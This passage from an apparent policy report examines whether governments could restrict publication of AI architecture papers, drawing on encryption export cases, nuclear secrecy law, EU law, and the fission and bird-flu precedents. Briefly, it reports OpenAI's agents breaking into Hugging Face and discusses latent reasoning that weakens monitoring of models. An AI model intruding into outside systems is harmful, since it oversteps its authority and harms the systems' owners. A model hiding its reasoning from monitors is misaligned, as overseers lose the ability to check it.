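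In July 1977, an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference. He warned that publishing such work might break the arms-export rules. On a Stanford lawyer's advice, Hellman presented two papers himself, because a long court case could have ruined the careers of the students who would otherwise have given them. The government did not prosecute him, but the threat was credible. The rules covered technical data as well as equipment, and a talk might count as an export if foreigners could attend. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials used the rules to restrict academic research even at open meetings inside the United States.

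The government could also stop inventors from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, in force since 1952, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret for as long as the national interest requires. Breaking an order could bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering an encryption device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. Both complained publicly, and the government lifted the orders within months. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined both invention secrecy and the government's treatment of public cryptography.

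The act covers more than cryptography, so officials could in principle use it on a patent application for a neural network architecture. But if a researcher posts a paper without seeking a patent, the patent office has nothing to withhold.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

In the summer of 1980, the NSA tried to influence cryptography research through grant funding. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, had applied to the National Science Foundation for grants. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told the foundation that openly publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men contact the NSA about funding instead. The dispute reached the front page of *The New York Times* that August.

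The NSA then settled for cooperation. In 1981, a committee organised by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send their papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Landau presented the agreement as the end of her field's freedom from government restraint.

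It is hard to say how many papers the review affected. Authors could ignore it, and a count of submitted manuscripts would miss researchers who quietly chose another subject. The review did not stop the field from growing, since by the 1990s cryptography was a busy academic discipline with a large civilian industry.

### How Snuffle became a munition

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can work out the original. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that people could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. His code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

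In June 1992, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the code for Snuffle, his encryption algorithm, and a paper explaining it. The department replied in August that Snuffle was a defence article, without making clear whether that included the paper. He asked again in 1993, listing five items separately, and officials told him that all five were defence articles. Bernstein sued in February 1995. That June, the department said that the paper did not appear to be covered. It did not give a definite answer until July 1996, four years after his first request.

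Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. In April 1996, she ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that licensing encryption software under the arms rules was an unlawful prior restraint.

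Patel applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which allows licensing of speech only with certain safeguards. The licensing system must decide within a short, fixed time and allow prompt review by a court, and the censor must go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed. The arms rules lacked adequate safeguards. Patel also found their exemption for academic material too vague, but she upheld the definitions of "defense article" and "export".

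President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department a few weeks before Judge Patel's December ruling. His order stated that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contained, which looks like an attempt to avoid the free-speech problem. In August 1997, Patel struck down the new rules as well. The rules required a licence to export encryption code on a disk but not to export the same code in a printed book, a provision she called "intriguing if somewhat baffling" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 1997).

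### The appeal ruling that the court withdrew

The government appealed, and in May 1999 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority reasoned that the licensing rules applied directly to scientific expression, left officials almost unlimited discretion, and lacked the procedural safeguards that *Freedman* requires.

Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules gave no more specific guidance. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court.

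The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that people write source code to be read, and that a computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that control the machine. More importantly, they held that speech with a practical function is still constitutionally protected. They compared cryptographers' code to mathematicians' equations, and had "no doubt" that courts would treat a licence requirement for publishing equations as a possible prior restraint.

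Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to explain ideas, but thought that most people export encryption code to encrypt messages. He therefore saw the rules as regulating the export of a tool, and thought Bernstein should have challenged only their application to him instead of asking the court to strike them down altogether.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it left open whether a better-designed licensing system could be constitutional. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the judges did not have to decide whether it would.

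The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* expressly gave no opinion on whether object code is speech, because Snuffle did not involve any. People who apply the case to AI sometimes miss this limit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights, and cite the Ninth Circuit as having rejected the idea that object code is speech. *Bernstein* does not settle whether weights are protected, though Mark and Scher may still be right about them, since people cannot read weights as an explanation of anything.

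They also write that the government withdrew the case. In fact, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's May opinion when a majority of the court's eligible active judges voted on 30 September 1999 to rehear the appeal before a larger group (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Later courts therefore do not have to follow the opinion's reasoning, though they may find it persuasive.

The larger group never decided the appeal. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the case went back to Patel. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer told her the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. She then dismissed the case because Bernstein faced no immediate threat. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, said the dispute had ended "for now". He had won four decisions against the earlier rules, but no appeal ruling in his favour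 remained in force.

### Junger v. Daley

The appeal ruling that survived came from another court. Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997, the Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained any of the controlled software.

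Junger lost in the district court, where the judge considered encryption code too functional to deserve First Amendment protection. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. The judges held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

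The ruling did not strike down the export controls. The judges said that courts should consider what code can do when deciding how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can sometimes outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce that harm "in a direct and material way". They sent the case back so that the lower court could examine the relaxed rules.

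*Junger* therefore gives an AI researcher a basis for challenging a restriction but doesn't guarantee success. A government that wanted to ban the publication of looped architectures would need evidence that loops cause harm and that a publication ban would reduce it. The researcher would probably cite OpenAI's claim that recurrence did not make Astra harder to monitor.

Article VIII might also be vulnerable under the reasoning in *Bernstein*. It gives officials more guidance on what to restrict than the encryption rules did, but no criteria for choosing between monitoring a project and banning it. Signing a treaty would not solve this, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment.

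### What the controls delayed

The controls had more effect on products than on ideas. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but often had to export a weaker version. Web browsers for foreign customers commonly used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has far more. The weak export versions made it easier for the NSA, or anyone else, to read the traffic.

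The rules continued to harm security after they ended because many websites kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption for compatibility. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and servers into using these versions.

The restrictions also discouraged research and criticism. A 1981 report for the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, predicted that the United States would probably invest too little in basic research on system security if policy stayed the same. In the 1990s, Bernstein spent years unsure what he could publish, and Junger did not post his programs. Software companies had reason to keep quiet because they depended on the officials they might have criticised. The Ninth Circuit panel cited evidence that some people in the field were already censoring themselves to protect future licence applications.

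Nobody can measure the research that the restrictions prevented, but they visibly delayed the arrival of strong encryption in ordinary products, probably by several years.

### What the controls failed to stop

The public-key methods of the 1970s were in print before the US government had settled how to respond. Secrecy had also failed to prevent others from discovering them. British government cryptographers discovered the same basic methods between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret, but Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group found them independently within a few years. Britain revealed its earlier work only in 1997.

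In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government opened a criminal investigation but never charged him. His supporters later used the exemption for print by publishing the program's source code as books, shipping them to Europe, and scanning the pages back into a computer. The government had reserved a right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but using that right would have meant requiring licenses for books.

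### Why the government gave way

By 1996, online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American software companies were afraid of losing customers to foreign competitors who could sell it. As a compromise, the government let companies export software with 56-bit keys after a one-time review if they promised to develop products with key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a customer's key. Stronger products could qualify for export if they already had key recovery.

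The compromise did not last. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Companies did not want to sell products built to let governments read messages, and foreign customers did not want to buy them. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a review, and let people post freely available source code online if they notified the government.

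The courts contributed to this, though it is hard to tell how much. The government changed its rules while the larger Ninth Circuit panel was waiting to hear *Bernstein*, and so avoided a possible defeat that would have bound every federal court on the West Coast. But business pressure had been building for years and might have been enough without any lawsuit.

### Export law and an architecture paper today

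American export law now treats an ordinary architecture paper much as it treats other science. The Commerce Department's export rules exclude published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a paper on an open website or presenting it at an open conference counts as publication. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign reviewers if they intend to publish it. Code released with the paper falls under the same exclusion. Published encryption software still has special conditions, but those don't apply to a program merely because it contains a neural network.

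A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A university group can therefore discuss a new attention mechanism with foreign students before the paper is finished, but a company that plans to keep its design secret can't rely on this exclusion.

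Such a company must also consider deemed exports. If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the law treats the conversation as an export to China. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology, the country and the recipient.

The exclusion for published information makes it hard to use export controls to stop dangerous designs from spreading. A company might need a licence to describe a secret architecture to one foreign employee, yet it could publish the same architecture to the whole world without one. The Commerce Department could try to remove the exclusion for published architectures, as it did for encryption software in 1996, but it would then face the objections that Bernstein raised. A system that classified the research outright would have to pass an even stricter constitutional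 test.

In January 2025, the department tried to control trained models instead. As part of a wider rule on AI exports, it added the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to its control list. That threshold was a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The rule did not restrict published weights or papers about a model's architecture. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

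China also restricts the export of some algorithms. In 2020, it added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including methods for recommending content to users based on their data. The change gave the Chinese government a say in any forced sale of TikTok, the video app owned by China's ByteDance. The rules apply to transfers of technology through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so they are better suited to blocking business deals than preventing the publication of research. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have continued to publish details of their architectures.

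### How architecture research differs

An encryption program was useful as soon as someone installed it on an ordinary computer. Governments can let a paper on a new architecture circulate and still control the large training runs, whereas the NSA had no comparable bottleneck. An architecture is therefore easier to contain than a cipher, which also weakens the case for censoring the paper. That case becomes stronger again if better designs keep reducing the number of chips needed for training.

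Companies also have less reason to publish architectures than cryptographers had to publish ciphers. People trust a cipher only after outsiders have tried and failed to break it. A company can test an architecture itself and sell the model without explaining the design, as OpenAI has done with Astra. A government might therefore need to influence only a few companies to keep the most advanced designs unpublished. University researchers would be much harder to persuade, because their careers depend on publication.

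The encryption rules were also largely a national policy, so foreign programmers were free to write software that American companies could not sell. Article VIII would apply in both the United States and China, which would remove the most obvious competitor, but researchers could still move to other countries.

The public's interests also differ between the two cases. The Ninth Circuit panel noted that strong encryption could help people recover some of the privacy they had lost, so the controls protected the government's ability to listen but made everyone else somewhat less secure. A restriction on dangerous AI would be meant to protect the public itself. If the danger is as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that is a far stronger reason than the NSA had. But the NSA also predicted serious harm from publication, and outsiders could not check its evidence, so researchers would have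 reason to ask for better evidence this time.

Defining what to restrict would be at least as hard as it was with Snuffle. Bernstein left out the hash function and let the reader supply it. The designers of a looped transformer could similarly publish the layers without the loop, which a programmer could add in a few lines. A ban on only the complete design would miss this version, but extending the ban to the parts would cover much of ordinary machine learning.

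## Classifying AI research as nuclear research is classified

American nuclear secrecy applies earlier than the encryption rules did, which covered a cipher when somebody exported or published it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information is an official secret as soon as someone writes it down, even if they have never worked for the government.

Some AI researchers think algorithms may need similar treatment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that governments and developers may have to restrict publications about methods for training powerful models with fewer resources. It lists the nuclear rules among the precedents to study. Mark and Scher examine how well a classification system for AI research would hold up in American courts. They consider it a sound policy in principle, but expect serious legal problems. Such a system would be one way for the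 United States to carry out the ban on publishing in Article VIII of the MIRI draft.

### Restricted Data

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and rewrote it in 1954. The act created a category of information called Restricted Data. According to DOE's *Restricted Data*, a definition from the US Department of Energy, it covers all information about three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
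- the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium)
- the use of that material to produce energy

Most other official secrets are classified only after an official judges that their release would harm national security. Under the executive order that governs this process, the information must also be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. A university's paper on looped transformers would normally meet none of these conditions.

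Information can be Restricted Data without any decision to classify it and without any government involvement. If a physicist at a university works out a new way to build a warhead, her notes are Restricted Data because of their subject. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Under the rules on disclosure, a researcher commits a crime if she passes the idea on intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that somebody will use it to do either. The government can also ask a court to stop her before she discloses it. Merely possessing the idea is not a crime under these rules.

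The act also provides for declassification. *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, a section of federal law, requires the government to identify and release data that can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The 1954 law also let private companies use nuclear information to develop power stations. An AI version would need a similar release process, because a design that looks alarming one year may be in textbooks five years later.

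### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has asked a court to enforce born secrecy against a publisher only once. In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. The article explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editor wanted to show that official secrecy was useless and kept the public from debating nuclear policy.

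Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, so the government sued on 8 March. The next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (United States District Court, W. D. Wisconsin, 1979), he wrote that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

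The magazine argued that Morland had only collected public information. Warren accepted that some of it was public, but found that the article also contained non-public concepts vital to the bomb. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, supported the government on this point. Warren added that choosing the right facts and putting them together took skill, so the combination could reveal something the separate facts did not.

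He did not think the article would let a reader build a bomb. As he put it, "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A country would still need a large industry and a team of capable scientists. But the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. By his count, 26 years had passed since the first successful American test, and only five countries had the hydrogen bomb. He thought even a delay could matter.

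Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court or legislature could repair the damage. Nobody could repair the damage from a nuclear war, which he might help cause by wrongly allowing publication. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The second mistake is so much worse than the first that comparing them can justify almost any restriction, unless the judge also considers how likely the harm is. Warren had evidence that the danger was real, since hydrogen bombs existed and several governments wanted one. Someone who used his reasoning to stop an AI paper would have to estimate how likely the paper is to cause harm.

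### Why the case settled nothing

Warren tried to avoid a ruling. He proposed that two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge mediate, but the two sides did not agree to this. He expected the case to reach the Supreme Court.

While the appeal was pending, the *Press Connection*, another Wisconsin newspaper, published a letter with much of the disputed information. The government dropped its case because there was no longer a secret to protect. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* printed the article that November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

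The only ruling on born secrecy comes from one district judge at an early stage of a case, and other courts don't have to follow it. Warren held that the act was not too vague or broad as applied to Morland, but he also found that Morland's article would cause grave harm and said he would have stopped it even without the act. His opinion therefore gives little support to a law that makes research secret because of its subject alone, whether or not anyone can show that it is dangerous.

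The outcome also shows that an injunction can do little once several people know the secret. The order bound the magazine for about six months, until a letter to a newspaper made it pointless. An architecture can be easier to pass on than a bomb design, because a recipient can test a few lines of code the same day.

### Mark and Scher's analysis

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI research at universities, because courts have long protected academic freedom. They think it would probably protect research at companies too, though perhaps less strongly, so a government might have an easier case against OpenAI than against a university.

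Mark and Scher distinguish administrative prior restraints from classic ones. An administrative restraint is a licensing system like the one Bernstein challenged, and courts can uphold it if it has the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. A classic restraint forbids publication outright, and courts presume it to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher consider the enforcement of a classification system to be a classic restraint.

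Classifying a paper does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers, a history of American decisions about Vietnam, were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them. The government still had to ask the courts to stop the newspaper from publishing them, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused.

Mark and Scher apply the test from that case to AI research, so the government would have to prove that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Potter Stewart wrote this test in a separate opinion that only Justice Byron White joined. Mark and Scher attribute it to the whole Supreme Court, an error that Warren noted. In its own short opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. A future court could therefore choose a stricter or looser test for AI, although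 lawyers usually cite Stewart's.

Warren himself loosened it. Stewart wanted harm that would "surely" follow, while Warren wrote that a "likelihood" of such harm was enough.

Mark and Scher conclude that a restraint on AI research would survive only with hard evidence. When they wrote in September 2025, they knew of no demonstration of AI causing destruction. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and a government lawyer would certainly cite this as evidence. But the break-in shows only that capable models can do harm, not that any particular paper on architecture would cause more of it.

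A government might instead let people publish and prosecute them afterwards, which is not formally a prior restraint. The law would still restrict speech based on its subject, so a court would probably ask whether it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher defend limits on releasing models by citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching legal skills to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The case offers less support for restricting research papers, because the law in *Holder* restricted help to named groups and left people free to speak to the public. It would better support a law against coaching a hostile government's AI laboratory than a law against posting a paper online.

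### Whether an architecture paper could meet the test

"Irreparable" is the easiest part of Stewart's test to satisfy, since nobody can recall a published design. "Direct" and "immediate" are much harder. A paper on architecture does no damage until somebody implements the design, gathers data and chips, trains a large model, and then misuses the model or loses control of it. Different people may take these steps months or years apart, and the government can try to stop them at most of these steps.

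"Attention Is All You Need," for example, introduced the transformer in June 2017. An official deciding whether to classify it would have seen a paper about machine translation. Even an official who guessed that the design would transform AI could not have named a direct and immediate harm. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years later, and people still disagree about whether the transformer has made the world more dangerous.

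Damage that depends on other people's work may still count as direct and immediate. Morland's article was harmless without a country willing to spend years and huge sums on a bomb, but Warren described its damage that way because the article would help such a country finish sooner. On his reasoning, a design that saved a hostile developer two years of work might qualify. But Warren knew what the other country would end up with. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so a judge would have to accept a prediction about the final product as well as about the steps towards it.

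The government's case would be much stronger if the dangerous model already existed. Suppose tests showed that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help an amateur make a deadly virus, and a researcher then wrote a paper on a design that cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, the high estimate of what the transformer saved. Somebody could then train an equally capable model with 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. On MIRI's assumptions, a 16-chip cluster could do that in about three weeks. A judge might well call that danger direct and immediate.

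But the government would need to prove the saving before the paper came out. If the researcher had tested only small models, neither side would know whether the saving held in large ones. Officials could find out by training a large model, but that would take time and create the thing they feared. They would also have to explain the evidence to a judge without revealing the design. Mark and Scher note that this problem already discourages prosecutions over nuclear secrets, because a trial can expose more classified information than the original leak.

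A paper on latent reasoning would be even harder to suppress. Latent reasoning weakens oversight but does not give anyone a dangerous ability, so it would cause harm only if the model misbehaved and other safeguards also failed.

Warren's point about public debate counts against the government here. Outside researchers need to know how information moves through a model to judge how much unwritten reasoning it allows, whereas citizens may not need a bomb's blueprint to have a view on nuclear weapons. If the model's design were secret, outside researchers could not calculate its opaque serial depth, and Redwood Research's plan for public reporting would depend on evaluators with security clearances.

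### Why Congress would have to act

No American agency has the power to classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that a president could not safely rely on old statutes to create a classification system.

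Two candidates for restricting AI research under existing US law are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Defense Production Act of 1950. NIST already works on AI, but its founding law only lets it set voluntary standards, so it cannot punish anyone. The Defense Production Act is more powerful, and President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs. But Congress wrote it to ensure that the country gets the goods it needs for defence. A court might accept that chips are scarce materials, but software that anyone can copy is harder to describe that way, and restricting research does not increase the supply of anything.

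The government has since used an older power, export controls, against models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to close access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to SecurityLab, a Russian news site citing the French news agency AFP. AFP called this the first time the government had used export controls to take a frontier model out of service. Some American partners soon regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. CIA director John Ratcliffe defended the policy and compared such models to nuclear weapons.

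Critics said the order amounted to licensing, and officials did little to explain it. It suggests that a determined administration will not always wait for Congress. But an order can cut off a company's customers because they need continuing access to its servers, whereas readers need to obtain a paper only once. Export rules also exclude published research, so they would not cover an architecture paper on an open website.

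### Rules that arrive too late

Even with a new law, an agency would have to decide which research to restrict and keep revising that decision as the field changed. Under the ordinary process, the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complex rule, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments.

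The compute needed for a given capability would fall by about half in eight months at the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, and by nearly four-fifths at Epoch AI's best guess. A rule based on how much compute a design saves could be out of date by the time it took effect.

The agency would also need permission before sending the same questions to ten or more companies or people. Mark and Scher say that getting permission can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268, because their total leaves out the final 60-day review. They point out that a new kind of architecture could require new questions and so restart the process.

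Congress could exempt the agency from most of this. The law already lets agencies make rules faster when the rules concern military or foreign affairs, or when the agency can show good cause. But courts are reluctant to accept claims of good cause, and in 2022 a judge struck down a federal mask mandate partly because officials had invoked good cause improperly.

Born secrecy is another way to avoid the delay of rulemaking. If Congress defined secret AI research in the law, a new design that met the definition would be secret at once. But the definition would have to cover architectures that nobody has thought of yet. A broad definition, such as any method that makes general-purpose AI more efficient, would turn much of ordinary machine learning into a state secret, and thousands of students would produce secrets without knowing it. A narrow one would miss the next architecture as important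 as the transformer. Congress would therefore struggle to write restrictions that are both clear and quick to take effect.

### What made nuclear secrecy workable

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as the best model for an AI law, and cautiously credit it with some success. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. Secrecy can explain only part of this, because nuclear weapons have other features that make them easier to control.

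| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Neural network architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising dangerous information | Weapon designs and methods of making bomb material are fairly distinct | One design may serve translation, medicine and general-purpose AI |
| Materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and closely guarded | Chips that companies sell commercially |
| Facilities | Reactors or enrichment plants | Data centres for the largest models, but a single machine for many experiments |
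| Researchers | Mostly government laboratories and their contractors | Mostly companies and universities |

The first row matters most for a secrecy law. An official who sees the dimensions of a bomb's core can be fairly sure what they are for, but the U-Net paper did not indicate how people would later use the design.

Much of the basic science of nuclear physics was already public when the government imposed secrecy, although physicists had voluntarily begun to withhold some papers by 1940. The government could still protect the later engineering, and a rival that understood fission still had to spend years making fissile material. Mark and Scher compare chips to that material and algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a better bomb design may use less plutonium but still needs kilograms of it, whereas nobody knows how far better architectures could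 reduce the number of chips needed.

Classification has a stronger purpose in AI than it had in nuclear physics, because in AI a single idea can weaken the control on materials. But companies already keep some designs secret, so a law would add the most secrecy at universities, where researchers have the strongest constitutional protection and are least used to keeping their work secret.

A law limited to the United States would also do little to restrict foreign researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Classification might slow the flow of ideas to China, but it would also cut American researchers off from one another's work. It therefore makes more sense as part of an agreement that China also enforces than as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

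### The position in the European Union

European law does not use the American test. The EU adopted its main law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. Article 2 exempts models and systems that developers build and use only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory in Paris can invent an opaque architecture, train a model with it and publish the results without breaking the act, as long as it doesn't release the model commercially.

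Once a company sells a general-purpose model, the EU's AI Act requires it to document the architecture for regulators, but not to publish the details. Developers who release a model under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements if they publish its weights and information about its architecture, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk. A European classification law would have to reverse this policy of rewarding openness.

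It would also have to respect Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and protects academic freedom. In a 2020 case about a Hungarian law that drove the Central European University out of Budapest, the EU's highest court interpreted academic freedom to include the freedom to distribute knowledge as well as to pursue it. That freedom would almost certainly cover publishing an architecture paper.

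Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights, even one whose wording sounds absolute. A limit must have a basis in law, leave the core of the right intact, serve a recognised public interest and go no further than necessary. Judges would ask whether a milder measure, such as controlling large training runs, could achieve the same thing. This test is more flexible than Stewart's, because the government would not have to prove immediate damage. A narrow and temporary ban on one well-understood design might pass, but permanent secrecy for all research on efficient AI probably would not.

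The decision to classify might fall to member states rather than the EU, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for national security. If France classified a design on national security grounds, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights might not apply at all, because it binds member states only when they carry out EU law. French courts and the European Court of Human Rights could still review the decision. The European Court of Human Rights can allow prior restraints, but it examines them with particular care.

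Europe's precedent for nuclear secrecy is much narrower than the American one. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 allows secrecy for information from the European nuclear research programme if its release could harm a member state's defence, but it does not automatically make every private discovery about nuclear weapons secret. A European government that wanted to make AI discoveries secret automatically would have to write most of the law anew.

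## Withholding papers: laboratories, journals and conferences

Physicists began keeping fission research secret seven years before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher quote Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, as saying that "secrecy was not started by generals". He held the physicist Leo Szilard mainly responsible. Laboratories, journals and conferences could hold back papers on new architectures in the same way. They would need no new law, and the First Amendment would not stop them, because it limits only the government. But a result would stay secret only as long as everyone who had it agreed to withhold it.

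### Fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the reaction could sustain itself and might power a bomb. In February 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists keep any discovery of such neutrons to themselves. Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Fermi had asked an American journal to delay their own papers, but allowed publication once Joliot-Curie refused to join in. In late April, days after the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

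The physicists had more success after war broke out. In 1940, Fermi and a colleague at Columbia University measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and the result showed that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which was so scarce that they never had enough for their key experiments.

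Mark and Scher cite Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of American classification. Quist considers the carbon paper probably the most important one that physicists withheld, and thinks the German project might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. That is plausible but uncertain, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities in the graphite had spoiled the measurement, and the army thought purer graphite would cost too much.

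That summer, American journals began sending papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which asked authors to delay publication. The carbon result stayed secret until after the war. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

The physicists who withheld the carbon result used it themselves. Fermi's team built its first reactor from graphite and started it in Chicago in December 1942. Szilard wanted to keep the result from Germany but did not want to stop the research.

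For AI companies, the closest equivalent to the carbon measurement is an expensive test of whether a promising design still works in a large model. Keeping the results of such tests secret could slow a company's rivals more than hiding the design itself. But the physicists had unusually good conditions for secrecy. Only a few groups could do the work, and most of them feared the same enemy, whereas AI companies mainly compete with one another.

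### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In August 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers were on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. Each group had made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

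That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods or the specific mutations. The board had no power to enforce this. The journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them, but nobody found a workable one. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they extended to a year.

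The board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously to back full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to back Fouchier's. The new version of Fouchier's paper made it clearer that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The board had also heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds. Kawaoka's paper came out in May. Fouchier's followed in June, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export licence, so a government had a say in publication as well as scientists and editors. The board's request had delayed publication of the details by about six months.

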